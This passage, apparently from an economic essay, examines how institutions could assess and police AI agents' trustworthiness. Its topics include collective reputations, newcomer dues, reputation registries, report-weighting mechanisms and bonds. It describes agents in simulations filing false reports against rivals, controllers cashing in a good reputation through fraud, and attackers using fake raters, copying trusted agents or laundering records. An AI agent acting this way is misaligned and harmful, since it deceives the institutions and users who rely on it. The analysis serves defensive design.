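In the example with 100 deployers, if each had a separate and accurate record, a deployer would get $100,000 in return for spending $5,000 on care. Separate records would also put some pressure on the developer, because a flaw in the model would damage every deployer's record, but the flaw would be harder to spot. Suppose each deployer sends an institution 500 requests a month, of which five normally go wrong, and a flawed update spoils one more request in every thousand. The average deployer's monthly count of failed requests rises from 5 to 5.5, which looks like chance. The count for the whole class rises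 from 500 to 550, which would seldom happen by chance. An institution that keeps records at both levels can hold deployers responsible for their own conduct and still notice problems with the model.

### When sharing a reputation helps

Small deployers may have no useful reputation unless they share one. If seventy deployers each had an agent that bought ten gift cards a month, each would need almost six years to reach the gift card shop's 700 clean purchases on its own. Under a common name they could reach 700 in a month, but the shop would have to assume that they all behave alike.

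Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Brands*, show that sharing a reputation can make small producers invest in quality when they wouldn't do so alone. Customers see too few of one producer's goods to learn much about that producer, but they see many goods from a brand. If the brand can detect and exclude members that don't invest, each member's incentive to invest keeps growing with the size of the brand. Without monitoring, sharing helps only up to a certain size, and only if investing makes high quality very likely. Beyond that size, one bad product hardly affects the brand's reputation, so members stop investing. The theory assumes that producers can recognise one another's ability even though customers can't.

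The incentive to invest also depends on ownership. If one company owned all n products of a brand, its incentive to invest in each would be n times as strong as if they had separate owners, because it would gain from the effect on all of them. In the deployer example, a company that owned five of the 100 deployers would gain $5,000 from care at any one of them, just enough to cover the cost.

The evidence Fishman and colleagues cite fits both sides of the theory. Restaurants in chains are cleaner than independent ones, but within a chain, company-owned restaurants tend to be cleaner than franchised ones. Italian wine brands have better reputations when they produce more bottles and worse ones when they include more producers. In a laboratory market, more sellers invested in quality when buyers knew the average record of all sellers than when buyers knew only their own seller's record. But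 average quality fell as the number of sellers grew.

A shared name can also stop its members from becoming complacent. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) compares two firms that sell under their own names with the same two firms under a shared one. Suppose only a competent firm that makes an effort can produce a good result. One good result then proves that a firm is competent. While customers remember it, another can't raise their opinion of the firm, so the firm is tempted to stop making an effort. Under a shared name, customers don't know which firm produced the good result, so both firms still have reason to prove themselves. But each can also rely on the other's future work. This matters less to impatient firms, so sharing a name gives stronger incentives when firms are impatient enough, especially if customers think well of them from the start.

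Misconduct by AI agents has a different pattern, because good conduct is normal and one bad act can reveal a lot. Neeman and colleagues find that their result about customers' opinions reverses in such markets. Sharing a reputation helps firms that customers distrust at first, if the firms are not too patient, because one failure no longer completely ruins a firm's name. But it weakens the incentives of firms that customers already trust. A shared name may therefore suit unfamiliar deployers better than established ones. However, the main model has only two firms, so each carries half of the shared reputation, far more than one deployer in 100 would.

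Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024), in *Collective Quality*, reach a similar conclusion by considering whether good or bad news about quality becomes public. In wine, critics mostly report good bottles. A producer earns the full price if a critic recognises its quality and otherwise gets a price based on its group's reputation. The better that reputation, the less the producer gains from making good wine. Free-riders lower the group's reputation, which gives the most efficient members a stronger reason to make good wine.

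Suppose critics recognise two thirds of good products, and producers' costs of making a good product are spread evenly between zero and the full price. The formulas in *Collective Quality* then imply that half of all products are good under one shared name, compared with 45% if every producer has its own. Under the shared name, the good products also come from the producers who can make them most cheaply. But these producers would earn more alone, so the group breaks up unless it rewards them. One remedy is to charge every member a fee and pay a bonus to those with recognised quality.

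Institutions are more likely to hear about an agent's misconduct than about its routine honest purchases. When only bad news gets out, a producer with a good reputation has more to lose, so a strong reputation encourages quality and a weak one destroys the incentive. With the same costs, half of the producers would still make good products if two thirds of bad products were exposed, but none would if only half were. Bonus clubs don't work here either, because there is no news of good conduct to reward.

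### How newcomers inherit a bad name

A deployer that joins a class inherits the record of the class's earlier members. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, showed that newcomers can suffer for their elders' "original sin" long after those elders have gone. The theory depends on outsiders seeing each member's past conduct imperfectly. Outsiders could ignore the group's record if they saw that conduct perfectly, and no member would have a reason to protect its own reputation if they saw none of it.

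The working paper, Tirole (1993), shows the mechanism most clearly, using corruption as its main example. Applied to AI agents, the model has deployers who are always careful, deployers who never are, and opportunists who are careful only when it benefits them. Each quarter, a deployer meets a new institution, which gives it full or restricted access. If the deployer has ever misbehaved, the institution finds out with probability *x*. Otherwise the institution sees a clean record and must estimate how many deployers with clean records can be trusted, without knowing how long this one has been in business.

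Let *G* be the quarterly cost of care and *B* − *b* the extra value of full access. A clean record becomes useful after *T* quarters, and δ is how much a deployer values a dollar next quarter compared with one now. For an opportunist with a clean record, care pays if:

$$G < x\,\delta^{T}(B-b)$$

Suppose care costs $3,000, full access is worth an extra $10,000, and institutions discover past misconduct half the time. Each quarter, one deployer in ten leaves and a new one replaces it. This turnover and ordinary impatience together make δ about 0.88. In a trusted class, a clean record is useful from the next quarter, so *T* is 1. The right-hand side is then about $4,400, which is more than the $3,000 that care costs, so opportunists take care.

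If cheating is so profitable for a single quarter that every opportunist does it, they have no reason to stop when everything except the records returns to normal, because in this version of the model further cheating doesn't make exposure any more likely. If 30% of deployers are always careful, 10% never are and 60% are opportunists, then among deployers with clean records, the share that will behave drops from 94% to 53%, and institutions that require at least 80% will restrict them all.

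Even if every newcomer were careful, that share would not pass 80% until the tenth quarter. A deployer that joins in the first quarter would have to wait nine quarters for its clean record to become useful, which reduces the right-hand side to about $1,600. It therefore cheats from the start. The next quarter's newcomer is in the same position and does the same, so the class keeps its bad reputation even after every original offender has left. One bad quarter is enough to rule out a return to trust here, whereas in the Coate and Loury model described earlier, distrust could be self-fulfilling whatever had happened before.

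Tirole shows that a one-period crackdown can reduce corruption during that period and have no effect afterwards. In the example, a crackdown would have to keep deployers honest for five quarters to have a lasting effect. Newcomers would then be only four quarters away from full access, just close enough to make care worthwhile.

Replacing deployers faster doesn't necessarily help either. If 20% left each quarter, the wait would fall from nine quarters to four, but newcomers would also expect to leave sooner and so care less about the future, which would reduce the right-hand side to only $1,900.

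Better information about individual deployers helps much more. If institutions discovered past misconduct 90% of the time, 83% of deployers with clean records would be trustworthy in the first quarter after the shock, and newcomers would get full access immediately. Seeing when each deployer started would also help, because institutions could then separately judge those that arrived after the scandal.

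In *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, Levin (2009) extends the theory to changing conditions. A group with a good reputation can keep it when conditions get worse, while a group with a bad reputation may not recover when conditions improve. A safer model version might therefore do little to improve the reputation of a class whose deployers have already lost institutions' trust.

### What a developer can do about careless deployers

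In the example with 100 deployers, each careful deployer brings the developer $10,000 a year. Taking care loses the deployer $4,000, so the developer could cover that loss and still gain $6,000. The developer would need evidence that a deployer had taken care, because cutting fees for everyone would do little to encourage it. Even if the developer gave up its whole $1 million, each deployer's return from its own care would rise only from $1,000 to $1,100.

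The developer can also do the work itself. Nocke and Strausz argue that under a shared brand the global player should take over some tasks that local players could do more cheaply. They suggest this may help explain why Amazon offers to handle storage, shipping and returns for its merchants. Similarly, a developer that could filter out planted instructions for $7,000 per deployer should do so, even though the deployers could do it for $5,000 each.

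A third option is for the developer to require care in its terms of use and exclude deployers that break them. If exclusion costs a deployer $100,000, a chance of being caught above 4% outweighs the $4,000 it saves by breaking the terms. The developer could then protect the class's record by thoroughly auditing five deployers a year, chosen at random. But if an excluded deployer can move to another model family for $20,000, the chance of being caught must be above 20%. A developer that has released its model's weights may not be able to exclude anyone.

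Exclusion is also a weak threat when a class already has a bad reputation. Tirole argues that workers in a firm with a poor reputation earn less from staying, so they have less to fear from being fired, and their poor work keeps the reputation low. If distrust had reduced the value of belonging to the class to $3,000, a deployer wouldn't spend a net $4,000 on care even to avoid certain exclusion. Tirole concludes that such a firm may be able to recover only by dismissing its whole workforce, including the honest workers. A developer could similarly suspend all its deployers and readmit those that pass a check, though many might leave for good.

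Developers may not want to exclude careless deployers. One such deployer costs the developer about $10,000 a year by damaging the class's record. If the deployer pays $15,000 in fees, a developer that looks only at its own income will keep it, even though it costs the other deployers $99,000. An institution should therefore be cautious about a developer's promise to police its deployers, particularly those that pay a lot relative to the damage they do.

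Finally, a developer can divide its deployers into tiers with separate names. Fleckinger and colleagues find that an admission threshold works well when only bad news gets out. In their example with evenly spread costs, if two thirds of bad conduct comes to light, a group that admits only the two thirds of producers with the lowest costs can keep all its members careful, whereas only half of producers would be careful without the threshold. If half of bad conduct comes to light, a threshold raises the share of careful producers from zero to half.

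The developer can't see these costs directly, so it would have to use a proxy, such as a deployer's security staff or past incidents. A penalty or deposit could do better by making every producer careful, but like the bonds described earlier, it would have to be large if little misconduct were detected. The tier costs its members less, but it leaves those outside with a shared reputation that gives them no reason to be careful. An honest deployer that just misses the threshold would then share that reputation with the worst of the class.

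## Can a single AI agent have a reputation of its own?

In Tirole's model of inherited distrust, better information about individual deployers helped honest newcomers far more than a brief crackdown did. An institution could go further and keep a record for each AI agent. Such a record is useful only if the agent keeps the same identity and its behaviour stays much the same from one dealing to the next. If the record is also meant to discourage misconduct, someone must be worse off if the agent loses it.

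An AI agent's record might help to predict misconduct without giving anyone a reason to behave well. Similarly, a used car's service history helps to predict breakdowns, although no penalty would make the car more reliable.

### Why newcomers must pay dues

On the internet, someone with a bad record can easily come back under a new name. *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that people can still cooperate a good deal if newcomers accept poor treatment from those with established reputations.

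Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent gains $200 by cheating the gift card shop and that the shop always finds out. If newcomers get the same access as agents with long clean records, a cheat can return under a new name and lose nothing. But if full access is worth $10 a week more than a newcomer's access, 20 weeks of probation cost a returning cheat $200. If the shop discovers only half of all frauds, the probation has to last 40 weeks.

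Honest newcomers face the same initial distrust as cheats who return under new names, because others can't tell them apart. In Tirole's model, by contrast, newcomers suffer because of what earlier members of their group did.

Friedman and Resnick consider a large number of players who meet at random, have finite lives, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes. They prove that no equilibrium in this game sustains significantly more cooperation than paying dues does. The mistakes matter because, without them, a community could trust every newcomer and threaten to punish all of them after a single offence, and it would never have to carry out the threat. Occasional mistakes would force it to do so repeatedly.

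One way to avoid dues is to charge for identities. A $200 entry fee would deter the cheat as well as 20 weeks of probation would, and the shop could then trust newcomers immediately. But the fee would keep out honest agents for which access is worth less than $200. Another way is to give everyone one free identity that they can't replace, but this only works if somebody can tell who already has one.

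Free identities also let one person pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Fake customers can praise an agent or complain about its rivals. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful scoring system can withstand such attacks if it is symmetric, meaning that its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who gave them. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, and an attacker creates 1,000 fake ones that rate one another exactly as the real ones do. Because the two groups have the same pattern of ratings, the best real agent and its fake twin must get the same score, and the attacker can use the twin.

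A system can avoid this result by treating some raters differently from others. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* notes that Cheng and Friedman also found asymmetric systems of this kind that resist fake identities. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments by AI agents, relies on limits that agents set on how far they trust one another. If honest agents extend a total of $500 of credit to an attacker's agents, the attacker can't raise that total by adding a thousand more fakes. However, an honest newcomer whom no trusted party knows gets no credit either, so newcomers are still at a disadvantage.

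### What can change behind an agent's name

Making identities costly would not stop an agent from keeping its name while its parts change. Hu and colleagues compare rating an AI agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, because the same name may refer to a different actor each time.

They list eight conditions for a working reputation system. The agent must have a lasting identity that is hard to replace, deal repeatedly with the same community, and keep behaving in similar ways. Others must be able to observe its conduct, and both they and the agent must remember it. A bad reputation must harm the agent, and others must learn from what happens to it. In their view, four features prevent AI agents from meeting these conditions.

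| Feature | What it means | What it mainly undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Modular assemblage | People can swap the model, prompt, tools or memory separately | A lasting identity |
| Persona fluidity | A new prompt can make the same model behave very differently, and behaviour can drift during long conversations | Similar behaviour over time |
| Detachable memory | Use doesn't change the model's weights, and operators can erase or edit stored memories | Learning from penalties |
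| Trivial fungibility | Copying or replacing an agent costs almost nothing | An identity that is expensive to replace |

These features make it possible to launder a record. A deployer can swap the configuration, building up a good record with a careful model and then moving to a cheaper one under the same name. This can happen without bad intent, since providers regularly update their models, sometimes without notice. A deployer can also start afresh, which is the problem that dues address.

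The third is to copy a trusted agent. An attacker can send a model enough queries to train an imitation that behaves much like it, then alter the imitation and run it under another name. This seems the least serious of the three for a shop that keeps its records by name, because the copy starts with no record. It would be more dangerous for an institution that recognises agents by their behaviour.

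An AI agent's record still has some value after its prompt or tools change. In the safety tests described earlier, the model usually mattered more than the scaffold, so a new prompt or tool will often change an agent's behaviour less than a new model would. Hu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a reputation score for an AI agent is systematically misleading, and worse than a noisy estimate.

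How much value depends on how likely a hidden change is. Recall that the gift card shop loses $200 on a dishonest request, can buy a perfect check for $0.50, and deals with a class in which 2% of requests are dishonest. Suppose an agent's record is so long and clean that the shop would expect no fraud at all from the same configuration. Let *h* be the chance that someone has changed the configuration since, in which case the agent is no better than the class average. Without a check, the expected loss per request is:

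$$h \times 0.02 \times \$200 = \$4h$$

When *h* is above 12.5%, this exceeds the price of the check, and no record is long enough to justify skipping it. A record of 700 clean dealings was just enough before, but even a 5% chance of a hidden change raises the expected loss with such an agent to about $0.68. The shop therefore needs to know about changes at least as much as it needs a longer record.

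Configuration binding, one of three measures that Hu and colleagues propose in place of reputation, uses cryptography to link an agent's identity to its model, prompt, tools and memory, so that any change to these triggers a new evaluation and resets the record. It is hard to decide which changes should count. An agent's memory may change in every conversation, so if every change reset the record, the agent could never build one. But if only a new model counted, a deployer could remove a safety instruction from the prompt and keep the record.

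The other two measures are to monitor agents' actions as they happen and to restrict or stop an agent automatically when it departs from its declared behaviour. Both could prevent harm that a rating would only reflect afterwards. But a refund desk sees the agent's messages and little else, so a deployer or platform would have to do most of the monitoring, and the desk would need a reason to trust it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the three measures would work together in practice.

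### Who has something to lose?

A bad reputation is supposed to punish as well as warn. Hu and colleagues argue that punishing an AI agent achieves nothing. An agent may write about its remorse after reading in its prompt that it has been in a "virtual jail", but the lesson disappears when the context is reset. Deleting the agent doesn't help either, because an identical copy can replace it within seconds.

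An agent's record can attach to its deployer. Companies have no bodies and feel no pain, yet their reputations influence what they do. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation works because of the people behind it, such as shareholders who can lose money and executives who can face prosecution. This is a good explanation, but it supports attaching the record to the deployer, which also has owners and managers who can lose money if banks refuse its agents.

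They accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to fail as work passes through more agents, leaving the blame with a person who had little understanding of, or control over, what happened. In the extreme case, an agent has nobody behind it, for example because another agent created it or because it is still running after its owner abandoned it.

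Agents that nobody answers for are the easier case for an institution that can choose its counterparties. A bank doesn't need to build reputations for such agents, because it can insist that someone accept responsibility for an agent before dealing with it, or demand a large enough deposit.

Long chains of delegation are harder to handle. The bank can hold the first deployer responsible for whatever the chain does, as a shop is responsible for faulty goods from its suppliers. This gives the deployer a reason to choose subcontractors carefully, but it works less well if the deployer can't tell good ones from bad ones. Ryoo found a similar problem with bonds when workers don't know their own ability.

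A record kept for the deployer also makes hidden changes less of a problem. If a deployer switches to a worse model under the same product name, the losses go on its own record, so the change hurts the reputation of the company that made it. The record will still lag behind the agent's behaviour, and the shop will lose money in the meantime.

But a deployer's name must also be hard to replace. A company with thousands of paying customers can't easily abandon its name, but a fraudster can register a new company or run an agent at home. For deployers who can easily start over, the institution must again rely on dues, fees or deposits. A deployer's record also pools many users, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular customer is lying about a lamp.

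Hu and colleagues also consider whether better technology might solve the problem. Training can make a model's character more stable, but people could still swap or copy the model. Penalties might have a lasting effect on agents that learned continuously from experience, but those agents' behaviour would also keep changing, making old records less useful. Hu and colleagues also discuss a legal proposal for "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AI systems would run, and which could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Such a company would have assets to lose and a human owner whom a court could find, and the reputation would belong to the company, whatever models it used.

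### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Even a valuable reputation may not keep an agent honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles other people's money and whose controller can abandon the agent's identity. A better reputation brings in more business, so the controller has more to lose by cheating but can also steal more.

The model describes reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, *F*, is how good the agent's ratings are, and the maturity, *M*, is how much evidence supports them. In the paper's numerical examples, the volume of business is:

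$$v = \sqrt{F \times M}$$

An agent with a perfect level but a maturity of only 0.04 gets 20% of the maximum business. One with a level of 0.81 and a maturity of 0.25 gets 45%. A new identity starts at 0.01 on both and gets 1%.

In each period, the controller chooses between honest work and cashing in. Honest work earns a fee *f* on each dollar of business, and the controller also decides how much effort to put into quality, which costs money now but improves later ratings. Cashing in takes a share θ of the money in the agent's hands. The controller then pays a reset cost and starts again with a poor reputation. A dollar in the next period is worth β dollars now. If reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit at risk, a better reputation makes cashing in more tempting when:

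$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the value of all present and future fees on a steady dollar of business. If the agent can steal more than that from each dollar, then the more business it has, the more it gains by stealing instead of staying honest.

Gatta and colleagues set the fee at 6% and the share an agent can steal at 70%. With β at 0.9, the future fees on each dollar are worth 60 cents, less than the 70 cents the agent can steal. If the most reputable agent handles $100,000 per period, a reset costs $5,000 at the paper's ratio.

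| Business per period | Value of honest work | Value of cashing in and starting again | Better for the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $9,540 | Honest work |
| $44,600 | $26,760 | $26,760 | Equal |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,540 | Cashing in |

The controller therefore behaves honestly while the agent is building its reputation and cheats once the agent handles more than about 45% of the maximum. An institution that gives an agent steadily more business because of its clean record could be bringing it to the point where fraud is profitable.

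The result is sensitive to how much the controller cares about the future. If β is 0.95, the fees on each dollar are worth $1.20, and honest work is better at every level. In the model, β is higher when clients arrive more often, so the same controller may be honest in a busy market and dishonest in a slow one.

The simplest remedy is to limit how much business one agent can handle, however good its record. With β at 0.9, a cap of $40,000 would keep this controller honest. Another remedy is to require a stake, a bond proportional to the agent's business. Suppose the stake is 10% of the business, and tying up the money costs 3% of the stake per period. At full volume, honest work is then worth $57,000, compared with about $55,500 for cashing in.

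The stake also costs the honest agent $300 per period, reducing its income from $6,000 to $5,700. This makes additional business less profitable, so the controller has less reason to spend money on quality to attract it. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for an agent that always stays honest, a larger stake never increases effort and may reduce it. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, which is about 8% in this example.

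Effort also falls, or at least doesn't rise, as an agent's ratings improve, because there is less to gain from improving them further. A longer record has the opposite effect, because it makes good ratings bring in more business.

In the numerical results, fraud was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the agent had to start again from nothing afterward than when it could keep its old identity with a lower rating. A site that only adds one bad review to a long record leaves the cheat with much of its reputation.

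The model fits an anonymous agent better than a known company, because the company could also face lawsuits or prosecution. It leaves out controllers who run many agents at once and use them to inflate one another's ratings. The formula also becomes less accurate when new ratings change a reputation quickly.

Just as a record of small purchases shouldn't automatically cover a large one, skill at one type of work may not carry over to another. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a separate record for each type of task. They imagine one agent with 500 debugging jobs, 92% of them successful, and another with 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, 85% of which succeeded according to expert reviewers. A single score would probably favour the first agent for a new audit, while separate records would favour the second. The proposal would also let new agents put up more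 collateral or start with low-risk tasks. It is only a design, with no test results so far.

### A public registry for agents

Some developers hope to give agents lasting reputations through a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for this on the Ethereum blockchain, with three registries. Two of them, for identity and reputation, have been running since January 2026.

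The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a digital token that points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry stores clients' ratings. In the first draft, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that bars only an agent's own controllers and operators from rating it. The standard leaves it to outside services to turn the ratings into a score.

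The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or supply cryptographic evidence of how the agent did it. These checks could make up for weak ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the registry on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

The registries don't tie ratings to an agent's configuration, so an owner can replace the model, prompt or tools and keep every rating. In the official discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the underlying language model is not part of the agent's signature. The standard also doesn't require a verified person or company behind the token. Since owners can transfer the token, someone could buy a good record, which takes less technical skill than any of the three kinds of laundering described above.

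Ratings don't have to come from real jobs either. Proof of payment is optional, and *AgentValve* reports that more than 98% of ratings on three blockchains had neither a declared payment proof nor a link to a task. If an institution required a score of 90, a single top rating would lift the median rated agent above that score on all three blockchains.

Xiong and colleagues collected data on more than 170,000 agents registered on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Most were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working address where others could reach them.

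The researchers also looked for coordinated groups of reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without valid ratings after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

According to *AgentValve*, the flags mark accounts that got their first money from the same source. That is strong grounds for suspicion, but some of these reviewers may be independent people who happened to use the same service. Even if many of the flags were wrong, the last row would be reason enough for a bank to ignore the scores, because someone who can make $200 from a fraud will not mind spending a few cents on praise.

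These figures come from the system's first few months and may improve. Public records could still be useful, since a shop could count only ratings with a proven payment from clients it already trusts. That would make the scoring asymmetric, which is the approach recommended in the theory of fake identities. Few ratings would currently pass this test.

### Discounting unreliable and outdated ratings

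Newer designs track how reliable the raters are. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbot services or shared a fishery. Half the agents were good and half bad, and all could report others for breaking the rules. In one version, the bad agents used a model trained on bad advice and insecure code. Nobody had taught these agents to misuse reports, but in the social media and chatbot simulations they filed many false ones against competitors. When every report led to removal, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

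A mechanism called RepVote gives each agent a reputation as a reporter. If checks have confirmed *v* of its reports and rejected *w*, the reputation is:

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+w}$$

Every agent starts with a reputation of two thirds. When agents report a competitor, their reputations are added together, and a small AI model checks the competitor once the total reaches two thirds. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a history of false reports needs other agents to report the same competitor.

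An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its reputation is still 0.52. An improved version, EscRepVote, makes each false report count more than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. The agent's reputation is then 0.07 after ten true and ten false reports, and below 0.01 after 100 of each.

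Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones, with 1 meaning no better than chance. Across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, EscRepVote scored between 1.8 and 4.5 and came first or second in 11. A rule that removed every reported agent scored between 0.7 and 3.1. A harsher rule, which also removed reporters whose claims failed a check, scored 6.8 in one case but only 0.7 in another, because it punished honest mistakes as severely as deliberate abuse.

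This is evidence that reputation can work among AI agents even if they feel no shame. EscRepVote mostly works by ignoring unreliable reporters, so it doesn't need to reform them. But the agents in the simulations couldn't return under new names. After one false report, an agent's reputation falls from 0.67 to 0.33, and a new identity would immediately restore it. In an open market, EscRepVote would have to trust newcomers less, and honest newcomers would again be at a disadvantage until they built a reputation.

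Cairn, a rating service for AI agents, addresses changes in behaviour by letting old ratings fade. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, designed it so that agents can look up a website, tool or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. A rating loses half its weight every three days. If μ is the estimated average rating and *n* is the amount of evidence left after this fading, the published score is:

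$$c\mu + (1-c)\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad c=\frac{n}{n+3}$$

With no evidence, the score is 0.5 and the confidence, *c*, is 0, so a reader can tell an unknown agent from a mediocre one. A single worst-possible rating lowers a new agent's score only to 0.46.

In simulations, Cairn detected 95% of agents that gave correct answers at first and then switched to wrong ones. For agents that made errors at a steady rate, the final score differed from their true accuracy by 0.017 on average. But the system broke down as the share of dishonest raters approached half, and if identities are free, an attacker could reach that share by creating more raters. Chard and colleagues describe fake identities as still a fundamental threat.

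Cairn's results also depended on how agents used the scores. It identified persistent liars almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random or favoured those with high scores, but its detection score fell to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when they dealt only with partners above a fixed score. That cutoff stopped new evidence from coming in, as refusing a class does, so individual agents need occasional trial access too.

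Chard and colleagues also tried Cairn on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An AI judge rated the trustworthiness of three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters. Its scores had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (0.03) or their standing on the site (0.02). However, the low scores mostly reflected lazy or self-promoting comments, so they are weak evidence of which agents would commit fraud.

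Fast fading protects against hidden changes, but it makes a long record hard to keep. With Cairn's three-day half-life, an agent would have to make about 162 clean purchases a day to keep 700 purchases' worth of evidence on its record. The household agent that buys one gift card a week would never have more than about 1.25. It could reach 700 only if the half-life were more than nine years, and its deployer would almost certainly have changed the model by then. The shop has to judge such an agent mainly by its deployer's record.

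## What can a trustworthy agent show that an untrustworthy one cannot imitate?

An agent with little track record can still win trust by doing something at the start that a dishonest agent wouldn't find worth copying. Economists call this a signal.

The standard theory comes from Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*, which showed why employers might pay educated workers more even if education taught nothing useful. In Spence's main example, a less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more able one is worth 2. Employers can see a worker's education but not their ability. Getting *y* units of education costs the less able worker *y* and the more able one *y*/2, because the more able worker finds studying easier.

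Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. For the extra 1 in pay, a more able worker will study if the required amount is below 2, but a less able worker won't if it is above 1. A requirement between 1 and 2 therefore produces a separating equilibrium, in which the two types behave differently and employers can tell them apart. If the requirement were below 1, both types would study and employers would learn nothing, an outcome called pooling.

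A signal separates good types from bad only if it is harder for the bad type to send. If it were equally hard for both, either both would send it or neither would. Even a signal that works can be wasteful. For example, when workers study to signal their ability to employers, the lowest requirement that separates the types leaves the more able worker with 1.5 after the cost of studying. If more than half of all workers are able, the able ones would do better if nobody studied and employers paid everyone the average.

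### Why good intentions and good writing prove little

Any agent can write that it will do only what its user authorised. If that sentence earned it better treatment, dishonest agents would write it too. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proves this for agents that hire other agents. When messages are free and nobody verifies them, no message can earn more trust than another in equilibrium, because everyone would switch to the one that earned the most.

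Self-written profiles have the same weakness. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent are standards that let agents find and use one another's services. According to Mittal, profiles under these standards describe how to call a service but have no field for how often it succeeds or what evidence supports that claim. A reliable provider and one that exaggerates can therefore publish identical profiles. Mittal proposes adding a success rate, the test behind it, the model version and an expiry date. A provider could still invent the success rate, so the useful part is evidence that others can reproduce.

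Good writing used to be a better signal because it took effort. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites an estimate that the link between the quality of cover letters and employers' replies weakened by half after an AI writing tool became available. Employers gave more weight to work histories.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that AI can even make strong applicants spend more on signals. Suppose that recognition as a strong applicant is worth $10, and each unit of quality in an application costs a weak applicant $2 and a strong one $1. (The numbers here and below are invented unless a source is named.) Slightly more than five units will deter the weak applicant, who would have to spend over $10 to match them, and will cost the strong one about $5. If AI reduces the costs per unit to $1 and $0.80, it takes more than ten units to deter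 the weak applicant, which cost the strong one about $8. The strong applicant spends more, even though each unit is cheaper, because AI has narrowed the gap between the two applicants' costs. In Vaccari's model, strong applicants do best by relying first on evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial.

A test of skill won't reveal an agent's alignment, however, because a dishonest agent may be just as capable as an honest one. The signal has to be more burdensome for an agent that is going to misbehave.

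### A bond that only honest agents would post

A bond can meet this condition because a dishonest agent is more likely to forfeit it. In the Coate and Loury example, a bond worked mainly by covering the institution's loss. Here, the deployer's willingness to post one is also evidence that the agent is honest.

Suppose access to an institution is worth *V* to a deployer, and misconduct would bring a further gain *g*, which the deployer keeps even if the institution finds out. The institution catches misconduct with probability *q* and then takes the bond, *B*. It also wrongly takes an honest agent's bond with probability ε. A dishonest agent's deployer expects to gain *V* + *g* and lose *qB*, while an honest agent's deployer expects to gain *V* and lose ε*B*. The bond keeps out the first and admits the second if:

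$$\frac{V+g}{q} < B \le \frac{V}{\varepsilon}$$

If access is worth $10, misconduct brings another $90, and the institution catches half of all misconduct but wrongly penalises 1% of honest agents, the bond must be more than $200 and at most $1,000.

| Bond | Expected result for an honest agent's deployer | Expected result for a dishonest agent's deployer | Who posts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $9 | $50 | Both |
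| $500 | $5 | −$150 | Only the honest agent's deployer |
| $1,500 | −$5 | −$650 | Neither |

Trustworthy and untrustworthy agents both post the $100 bond, so the institution still has only the base rate for the class to go on. Only trustworthy agents post the $500 bond, and no agents post the $1,500 bond.

Sometimes no bond works. The lower limit is below the upper one only if:

$$\frac{q}{\varepsilon} > 1+\frac{g}{V}$$

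In the example, the institution is 50 times as likely to penalise a dishonest agent as an honest one, and a bond can separate the two types only if that ratio is more than ten. No bond would separate them if the institution caught only 10% of misconduct, or wrongly penalised 5% of honest agents, or gave agents an opportunity to steal $490. A larger bond can't solve this, because it also raises the cost to honest agents. The institution must either judge misconduct more accurately or reduce what an agent can gain from it.

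Tying up money also has a cost. If that cost is 1% of the bond per dealing, the upper limit falls from $1,000 to $500, while the lower limit falls only to about $196.

Even when a suitable bond exists, deployers may not post it, because they have no reason to if institutions ignore bonds. Mittal uses a standard argument by the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps to explain why institutions should pay attention to them. A deployer that posted $500 would lose money unless its agent was honest, so an institution that receives the bond should infer that the agent is honest. Actual institutions might need time to start reasoning this way.

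### When the deployer pays but the model misbehaves

A bond influences someone who wants the money back, as the deployer does. But a misaligned model may make false claims because of a flaw in its training, no matter who loses the money.

Suppose the deployer gains nothing from such misconduct, and its agent misbehaves in a share *m* of dealings. With a bond of *B*, its expected loss per dealing is:

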